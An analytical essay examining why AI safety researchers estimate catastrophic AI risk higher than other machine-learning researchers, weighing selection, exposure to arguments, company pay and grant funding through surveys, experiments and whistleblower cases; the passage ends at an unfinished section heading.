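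A survey of safety researchers can't reveal how people arrived at their beliefs, which is what matters. Suppose that 500 of the original 10,000 researchers examined the arguments closely before choosing a career. In one case, 300 of them came to estimate the risk at 30%, and in another only 50 did. In both cases, the other 9,500 include enough worried people to bring the total to 1,000, so the safety field has a mean of 21% either way. Among the 500 who examined the arguments closely, however, the mean is 18.8% in the first case and 4.8% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to find the people who examined the arguments, weren't persuaded and went to work on something else.

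The record of lab staff is another reason not to dismiss a group because of how it formed. Lab staff are selected for optimism about the technology, but they have been among the most accurate about its recent progress, according to 80,000 Hours, which still expects progress to be slower than they predict, though perhaps by only a few years. Their record is on AI capabilities, so it isn't evidence that anyone's estimates of catastrophe are accurate.

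Low estimates at the summit also suggest that a person needn't think disaster likely to enter the field. A quarter of the attendees answered 14% or less, and at least one answered 5%, which is the median answer among machine-learning researchers. For many people, a 5% chance of losing humanity's future is enough to justify a career in safety. If most people who choose safety work do so because of how bad a disaster would be, rather than how likely they think it is, career choice would select less strongly for high estimates than the worked example assumes.

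None of the surveys described here collected estimates from people before they entered the field. The closest evidence is from the 2020 survey, in which 69% of respondents said that since their first year in AI safety or governance, they had lowered their probability that a single hostile system would quickly take over the world. So safety researchers do change their minds after joining the field, sometimes about the idea that first made it famous. But these respondents were recalling their earlier views, and they may only have come to think other kinds of AI catastrophe more likely. Their answers don't show whether their overall estimates rose or fell.

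A fellowship programme in AI safety could collect better data fairly cheaply by asking every applicant for a catastrophe estimate on the application form, promising that selectors wouldn't see it, and asking again each year. If future safety researchers already averaged 21% when they applied, and their classmates 4%, selection would explain the entire gap. If they averaged 10% when they applied and 21% three years later, selection would explain about 6 of the 17 points and something that happened afterwards would explain the rest. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a useful comparison group, because they were about as interested in the subject but didn't get the training or the colleagues. With 100 people in each group and answers as varied as those at the summit, the programme could reliably detect an effect of about 10 percentage points.

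A study that asks applicants for their risk estimates when they apply would not distinguish long-held beliefs from recently formed ones. Suppose one applicant has believed since her teens that technology will destroy humanity, while another started at 2% and reached 30% after a year of reading, just before he applied. Both would write 30% on the form, and researchers would attribute both estimates to selection. To separate the two cases, researchers would have to ask students for their estimates before they encountered the arguments, then track who read further, whose estimates changed and who applied.

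## Whether knowing more changes the estimate

Hearing the arguments about AI risk changes some people's estimates, but the measured shifts are much smaller than the gap between safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers. Most people who read a text, attended a talk or debated for weeks changed their estimates little. However, a safety researcher may have spent years on the subject, and no study has followed people for that long.

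### Four kinds of knowledge

At least four kinds of knowledge are relevant to estimating the risk of catastrophe: how to build AI systems, what the safety arguments are, how to forecast, and how new technology spreads through an economy. An engineer at a frontier lab knows what an unreleased model can do, but may never have read why a capable system might resist being switched off. A safety researcher knows that argument and the usual replies, but may have no record of accurate forecasts. A superforecaster has that record, but mostly learns about AI second-hand. An economist can explain why factories took decades to benefit from electricity, but may not know whether AI will face the same delays.

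Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because researchers know the technology and have watched it progress. 80,000 Hours concludes that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

Knowing more needn't move everyone's estimate in the same direction. An engineer who sees an unreleased model may expect advanced AI sooner, while an economist who studies the history of electricity may expect it later. So whether well-informed people are more worried than others could depend on how knowledge is measured.

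### What Field's respondents knew

Field tried to measure two of these kinds of knowledge directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students. ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that supplied most of his safety researchers, also funded the study. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This table shows the average ratings for six of them:

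| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
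| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The same reasoning suggests that 14 people from industry did. Safety researchers and academics differed by about 1.4 standard deviations on whether the risks are overstated, which is too large to be due to chance, even with only seven safety researchers. Academics and industry staff differed by only a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance.

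Field also asked how well people knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew it a little, and 63% had at most heard of it.

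The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

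Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This would fit a researcher who reads about instrumental convergence, finds the argument convincing and starts to worry. But a researcher who was already worried would seek out the research and learn the same term. A survey taken on a single date would record both as familiar and concerned, so it would not show which came first.

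The seven safety researchers alone could also have produced most of the correlation. They were about 8.5% of those who rated the statements, and differed from everyone else by about 1.4 standard deviations on whether the risks are overstated. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the term, the correlation in the whole sample would be about −0.22 (0.085 × 0.915 × 1.43 × 2), even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether the pattern holds among ordinary academics and engineers.

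The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. These differences in knowledge don't show that ignorance of safety research causes scepticism or, by the same reasoning, that ignorance of how AI works causes worry.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means. But 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, so at least about 14% accepted the idea without really knowing its name.

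Larger surveys have found similar associations. Among the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues also report a much wider gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That gap is probably a mistake, because they report the first group's median for an extremely bad outcome as 5%, and it would have to be above 10% if 71% had answered above 10%.

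The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree. Such classes mostly teach how AI works, so technical knowledge was associated with more concern, the reverse of what Field found. But students choose their classes, and those who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to study it.

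### What happens when people hear the arguments

Field's survey also included a small experiment. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three texts, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about advanced technology, though Joy's essay is mostly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, didn't mention AGI or extinction.

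Concern rose slightly after the reading, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. The small sample explains this at least as well as Field's view that people hold their worldviews firmly. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more in their final answers. Taking each person's earlier answers into account makes smaller differences detectable, but the study could still have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also very little time to change someone's mind about the future of humanity.

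Longer conversations seem to have more effect. In early 2022, Vael Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Quantitative analysis of interviews* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51% of those who answered a follow-up five to six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. About 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

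Gates contacted 86 of the original 97 interviewees again and 82 replied, so the result doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts. About 43% of the original 97 reported that the interview had a lasting effect on them. But they were answering the person who had interviewed them, and some may have said so out of politeness. There was no control group, and rapid AI progress in 2022 could have changed their views anyway. The question also didn't ask for a number, so "a lasting effect" could mean anything from a new interest in the subject to a much higher catastrophe estimate.

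The researchers were split over whether the two arguments were valid, and many of those who disagreed had specific objections. Some said companies would test AI systems and fix problems before releasing them. Others expected the usual course of AI development to solve the problem, or pointed out that humans often have bad goals too. Ignorance can't fully explain this scepticism, because these people had just heard the arguments and explained their objections.

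It was hard to predict whom the interviews would affect. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, while newcomers were perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect. Academics and industry staff were about equally sympathetic. The style of an argument may also matter. In a pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings to 28 machine-learning researchers, who preferred technical texts to philosophical ones.

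Of these studies, only the one at a Harvard event in March 2026 measured catastrophe estimates before and after a talk. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes, summarising the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered anonymous surveys both before and after.

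*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The table groups them by how much they had heard about the subject beforehand, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
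|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Attendees who knew the least about AI risk changed their estimates the most, as expected if the arguments were new to them and the others had already taken them into account. But before the event, familiarity with the subject was not significantly associated with estimates. If years of reading about AI risk usually raise people's estimates, the well-read attendees should have arrived with higher ones. Self-selection could have hidden such a pattern, because newcomers who choose to attend an event about AI killing everyone may already be unusually worried.

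The size of the shift is uncertain too. Soares co-wrote the study, which had no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. To answer the question, they also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which leaves out one of the main reasons for optimism. A follow-up some months later could have shown whether the change lasted.

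Longer debate with informed opponents had less effect. Eight weeks of it barely moved the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise. Scientists who collaborate with their critics on other subjects often keep their views too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The institute also suggests that personality, which more reading wouldn't change, may matter. The sceptics met deadlines more reliably, and some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences.

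None of these studies tested what happens when people hear only the strongest case that the risk is low. A better experiment would randomly assign AI researchers to hear either that case or the strongest case that the risk is high, then ask for their estimates six months later. With 200 people in each group, and answers as varied as those in the survey by Grace and colleagues, it could reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points. If the two cases moved estimates equally far in opposite directions, differences in the arguments people had heard could explain a gap between groups, but would not show which group was right.

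### Two older comparisons

The pattern of similar timelines and very different catastrophe estimates is more than a decade old. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked when such AI would have a 50% chance of existing and how likely it was, if it was ever built, to lead to an existential catastrophe.

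| Group | Invited | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups theoretical and the last two technical, but they also write that the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. That group gave the highest catastrophe estimate, so the split between theoretical and technical groups is weak evidence that knowing how to build AI makes people less worried. The AGI group also gave an extremely good outcome a 28% chance, compared with 17% for the philosophers and 20% for the most-cited authors. People who go to AGI conferences probably expect AGI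 to have very large effects, whether good or bad.

Selection also affected the responses. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which they drew the first two groups, and those groups were much more likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three answered, too few to show what the rest believed.

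The most-cited authors' mean of 8% is close to the 9% that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 on a very similar question, although researchers had learned a great deal about building AI in the decade between. The comparison is rough, because only 29 of the most-cited authors replied and the mean in 2022 was 14%, but it provides no evidence that progress in the field steadily raised or lowered its members' estimates.

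A second comparison from the same period was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reported that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, suggesting that AI researchers had no special insight into timelines. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

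Armstrong then repeated the comparison, using categories that did reflect people's work. The share predicting that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The data were very sparse, but AGI researchers resembled futurists more than they resembled other AI researchers. Technical knowledge alone therefore doesn't seem to explain their short timelines, and people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it.

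### How much of the gap knowledge could explain

The median catastrophe estimate was 25% among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 and 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. This gap is easier to compare with the shifts in the studies above when both are expressed as odds, because the same evidence should multiply people's odds by the same factor wherever they start. An estimate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so learning more would have to multiply a typical AI researcher's odds by about six to close the gap.

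The newcomers at Harvard moved from roughly 50% to 62%, which multiplies their odds by about 1.6. The same factor would raise an estimate of 5% to 8%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave odds 1.9 times as high as those who had thought little. Applying both factors would raise an estimate of 5% to only 14%, and doing so probably counts some of the same learning twice.

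If the whole difference between 5% and 9% in that survey came from learning, learning would account for a fifth of the gap in percentage points, or about a third in terms of odds. It could account for less if prior interest explains part of the difference. It could also account for more, because the researchers whom the arguments persuaded most may have left to work on safety and dropped out of the comparison. A year of careful study might also change people's minds far more than an evening at Harvard. But more than a thousand of the AI researchers said they had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal, and their median was still well below 25%.

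There is some evidence that technical knowledge of AI improves timeline forecasts. In the XPT, AI experts came closer than superforecasters to predicting how quickly language models would improve. Knowing the safety arguments changes some people's estimates, but no comparable test shows whether it makes them more accurate. The XPT's more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about AI. Economists' knowledge of how slowly technology spreads is a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth in the next few years, but it is much less relevant to whether a very capable AI would eventually kill people.

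The knowledge that would change a sceptic's mind may also differ from what safety researchers usually offer. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, who distrusted theoretical arguments, expected to learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned participants cared more about whether research on controlling AI would succeed. Results that mattered a great deal to one side would often have barely changed the other side's estimates.

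## Whether company pay changes beliefs or statements

An engineer with most of her savings in her employer's shares may gradually come to believe that its AI models are safe, or she may keep worrying but say nothing in public. An anonymous survey can reveal worries she hides, but it can't correct for a change in her beliefs.

In AI, there is better evidence that company pay changes what people say than that it changes what they believe. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares worth millions of dollars from former employees who criticised the company. Research on lawsuits, strikes and the housing market provides evidence that a financial stake can change sincere beliefs, but no published study appears to have measured this effect among AI lab staff.

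### Reasons to sound confident and reasons to sound alarmed

Shares in an AI company are worth more if investors expect fast progress, few accidents and light regulation, so shareholders gain from short timelines and low catastrophe estimates. Many other people could also lose money if AI slowed down, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios. A professor with an ordinary pension fund probably owns some of those stocks.

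A possible fall in the share price gives a junior employee little reason to stay quiet. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and an engineer owns $2 million of its shares, or 0.001%. If she published a warning that cut the company's value by $100 million, she would lose only $1,000, while a founder with a 2% stake would lose $2 million. The engineer has more to fear from her manager's reaction, or from a contract that lets the company take her shares away.

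Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, thinks companies gain more from sounding alarmed. In October 2023 he said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he was objecting to proposals to license AI development. A licence that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it had sales of $20 billion, but would bankrupt most start-ups. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder". In September 2026 he said that the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. The argument is that fear works as publicity because an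 AI powerful enough to kill everyone must also be able to do business tasks such as accounting.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 edition, between 41% and 51% did, depending on the wording of the question.

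He also points out that some company leaders were worried long before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in technology. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which safety would slip and hoped developers would cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one senior colleague saw safety as a distraction from the business.

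Warnings can also anger powerful people. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reports that President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown that September and harshly criticized Anthropic. Ng suggested there was a campaign, but Constantin writes that her publication looked into that month's wave of resignation posts and found people imitating one another, with no sign of coordination.

These replies are convincing against the claim that companies invented the fear of extinction, but less so against the milder claim that companies adjust how much they emphasize it to suit their interests. An executive who sincerely worried in 2013 may have noticed since then that expressing worry attracts customers and politicians. Amodei's early statements contain no probability to compare with the 25% he gave in 2025 for things going "really, really badly", so they don't show whether his estimate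 rose or fell as he became rich.

If company warnings are worthless as evidence, a listener should ignore them and keep her previous estimate. Ng therefore needs separate arguments about the technology to support his own estimate of about a one in 10 million chance of human extinction from AI over a century, which is 38,000 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for 2100. Incentives also count against some people who dismiss the risk. Start-ups and open-source developers gain from light regulation, so they have a reason to call the danger imaginary.

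### How much a warning should count

Courts have long given extra weight to testimony against interest, a statement that harms the person who makes it. Bayes' rule shows how much weight it deserves:

**odds after the warning = odds before × (share of worried staff who warn / share of unworried staff who warn)**

Suppose an outsider thinks an employee is equally likely to privately see a high risk or a low one. If warnings damage careers, perhaps 40% of employees who see a high risk will warn of it, along with 5% of those who see a low risk, who may have a grudge or want attention. After a warning, the odds that the employee sees a high risk are 8 to 1, up from even. If warnings help the company, 60% of those who see a high risk and 40% of those who see a low risk might give one, and the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1.

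| Effect of a warning on the speaker | Worried staff who warn | Unworried staff who warn | Odds after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | 5% | 8 to 1 |
| Helpful | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Equally likely to be either | 50% | 22.5% | 2.2 to 1 |

The bottom row is closest to the view of someone who has heard both Ng and Alexander and can't decide between them. It averages the shares in the rows above. The resulting odds are much nearer to 1.5 than to 8, because even a moderate chance that unworried people are also giving warnings makes a warning much less informative.

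These odds concern only what the employee believes. Giving up a fortune is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong. Suppose that two-thirds of staff would see a high risk if AI were very dangerous, and a third would see one even if it weren't. Under the conditions in the top row, 28% of staff would then issue warnings if AI were dangerous and 17% if it weren't. A costly warning would therefore raise even odds of real danger to only 1.7 to 1.

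The calculation also assumes that the outsider picked the employee at random, but the employees who appear in the news are those who spoke up. If only 1% of a company's 5,000 employees saw a high risk, and 40% of those said so, the public would still hear 20 sincere warnings.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a recent case of testimony against interest. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he was two months away from receiving it. He gained an audience of more than 100 million people for his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but he could hardly have counted on that when he resigned.

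Evan Hubinger's case is less clear. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Admitting this publicly could embarrass an employer, but Anthropic's chief executive had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, so Hubinger probably risked much less than he would have at a company that denied the danger.

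### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms OpenAI had been asking departing employees to accept. As Futurism quotes her, the agreement forbade them ever to criticise the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For the engineer in the earlier example, a public warning would have put $2 million at risk instead of $1,000.

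Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision allowing this and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Leaked documents then cast doubt on his account. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

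Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, the agreements make former staff's silence hard to interpret. In the top row of the table, 60% of worried staff stay silent, against 95% of the others, so silence is some evidence that a person isn't worried. It lowers even odds that the person sees a high risk to 0.63 to 1, or a 39% chance. If a contract cuts the share who warn by nine-tenths in both groups, to 4% and 0.5%, silence lowers the odds only to 0.96 to 1. The silence of people who left OpenAI under these terms is therefore almost no evidence that they thought its work was safe.

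Twelve days after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They listed risks from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that laws protecting whistleblowers were inadequate because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many dangers of AI break no law. They asked companies to do four things:

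- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop threatening people's equity over it;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support open criticism, provided that it protects trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", while Ng accuses the same companies of wanting regulation. Both could be right, because a large company may welcome a licence that its smaller rivals can't afford and still resist inspections of its own offices.

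Four of the five signatories who still worked at a lab withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left. This would be expected if a salary restrains what people will say publicly, but with so few people, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Two years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves endorsed the request in "Pacing the Frontier", only 24% of the signatories in its saved copy were anonymous.

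The letter contained no catastrophe estimates and few specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that confidentiality agreements may explain why the signatories didn't say more. They may also have had little more to tell, and outsiders couldn't know which explanation was right.

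### Three people whose incentives changed

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid the foundations for today's AI, worked part-time at Google for a decade and left in spring 2023. He wrote that he left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk more openly* (2023). CNN reports that he came to worry about the technology after years of working on it. By his own account, he became worried despite his job, which limited only what he felt free to say.

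Since leaving Google, Hinton has put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. We would need an estimate from his time there to know whether leaving raised it. Alexander counts him among the experts with no ties to a major AI company, but that has been true only since he resigned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in 2024 and wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which could have cost him about $2 million, according to Alexander. OpenAI later promised not to cancel any vested shares, so he may have kept the money. This doesn't weaken his testimony, because he expected the loss when he refused.

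In June 2024 Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI. Alexander reports that by October 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80%. Neither statement shows what he believed when he joined OpenAI. His stated reason for leaving suggests that his opinion of the company fell while it was still paying him, even though its shares gave him a financial reason to think well of it. But he now runs an organisation whose purpose is to warn about AI, and a much lower estimate would be awkward for it.

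Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta, Field described him as putting the risk at effectively zero. Alexander reports that LeCun has since left, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and still isn't worried. His consistency is little evidence against the incentive explanation, because both positions reward a low estimate, and a sincere sceptic and a self-interested one would have said much the same throughout. It would have been stronger evidence if he had moved to a job with no stake in AI.

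Former employees who join a rival provide another kind of testimony. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working for its competitor Anthropic, attacked Altman's honesty in a statement filed with a court. Markov no longer had an OpenAI salary to lose, and Anthropic might benefit from his criticism, so it deserves less weight than the same criticism from someone with nothing to gain. The court filing makes his statement somewhat more credible, since lying to a court is riskier than lying to a reporter.

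None of these cases measures an effect of pay on belief. People who leave and speak out are also a small and unusual group. An employee whose worries faded as her shares rose in value would have no reason to resign, and newspapers would not report that she stayed.

### Experiments that assign a stake at random

The best evidence that a stake can change sincere judgement comes from experiments on bargaining. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews studies in which people read extensive material about a legal dispute and then negotiated a settlement. The researchers assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant at random, so the two sides could have differed beforehand only by chance, yet each tended to judge as fair whatever suited its own role. Comparisons between lab staff and outsiders are much harder to interpret, because those groups may have differed before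 the staff were hired.

Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias made negotiations more likely to fail, and that it arose because people evaluated the evidence selectively. Correcting the bias led to more settlements. They found a similar bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) ran two earlier experiments, reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, in which people bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer the more each side's idea of fairness favoured that side. Some negotiators may have been bluffing, but people who lose money by holding out probably believe at least part of what they say.

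These results make it plausible that an AI engineer weighs evidence about danger differently from an outsider who reads the same papers. If anything, her stake is larger than the participants' was, because she may hold shares worth millions and spend years among colleagues with the same interest, whereas they played their roles only briefly. But the participants were judging what was fair, and self-interest biases such judgements more easily than forecasts that can be checked against events. Catastrophe estimates may resemble fairness judgements more than timeline forecasts do, since nobody will learn soon whether 1% or 10% was the better answer. The direction of the bias is also less predictable in AI, because a lab employee may gain from sounding either calm or alarmed, whereas a plaintiff always gains from a larger payment.

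If selective evaluation is the cause, the bias should be weaker in people who studied the evidence before they had a stake. Researchers could test this at a lab by checking whether staff who examined the safety arguments as students have changed their estimates less since joining than colleagues who first encountered those arguments at work.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people assumed that bankers had sold mortgage investments knowing the housing boom would end badly. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what such bankers did with their own homes. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold property between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

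The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans into investments. They used public records to trace every home that each person had bought or sold. For comparison they chose 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. This table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005, the year in which the difference in purchases was largest:

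| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The managers were buying homes when they should have been selling. After adjusting for age and for ownership of several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that managers bought clearly more than analysts, though the difference from the lawyers could have been chance. From 2000 to 2010, the managers' portfolios returned about 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts', and badly timed trades accounted for 2.7 of those points. Managers who sold mortgage investments did worse with their own homes than managers who bought them, although critics most suspected the sellers of knowing that housing was a bad investment.

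Cheng and colleagues considered several other explanations. Managers' incomes had risen sharply, but the analysts had also received raises. The managers might have borrowed heavily so that lenders would bear any loss, but the typical loan was close to 80% of the price in every group. They might also have bet against housing in ways that wouldn't appear in the records, but such bets were difficult and costly to make.

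The study is therefore good evidence that most of these managers weren't lying about the housing market, but it doesn't show why they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed pay could have distorted the managers' beliefs, and that even a rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. Optimists about housing may also have been more likely to go into mortgage finance.

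The main lesson for AI is that people close to a technology or a market can be sincerely wrong in the direction that benefits them financially. A lab employee's confidence may be sincere, and if so, stronger protection for whistleblowers won't change it. However, the housing study is no reason to assume that lab staff are wrong. An engineer's closeness to unreleased models might help her more than the managers' closeness to the housing market seems to have helped them.

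The method is also hard to apply to AI. A manager who foresaw the crash could sell a house and keep the money, but an engineer who expects extinction can't buy anything that will pay out afterwards. She may sell her company's shares because she wants safer investments, or keep them out of loyalty. Cheng and colleagues avoided data on share trading partly because loyalty distorts it. Savings are also ambiguous evidence of timelines. Someone who expects AI to replace her by 2030 might save more because her salary will end, or less because she expects everyone to be rich.

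Share sales could be used to test whether pay changes beliefs or only statements, if a company let some staff sell before others for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Researchers would ask all staff for an anonymous estimate of AI risk and a signed one, before and after the first sale. If the early sellers then raised only their signed estimates, the shares had been affecting what they said. If they raised both, the shares had probably been affecting what they believed.

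## Whether philanthropic funding shapes the estimates

Many safety researchers at universities and charities depend on grants from a few donors who think AI could cause a catastrophe. A researcher who decided that the danger was small might struggle to get another grant. Donors clearly affect how many people study AI risk and which questions they ask. There is much less evidence that grants change anyone's estimate, partly because donors tend to choose people who already share their concerns.

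### Who pays for safety research

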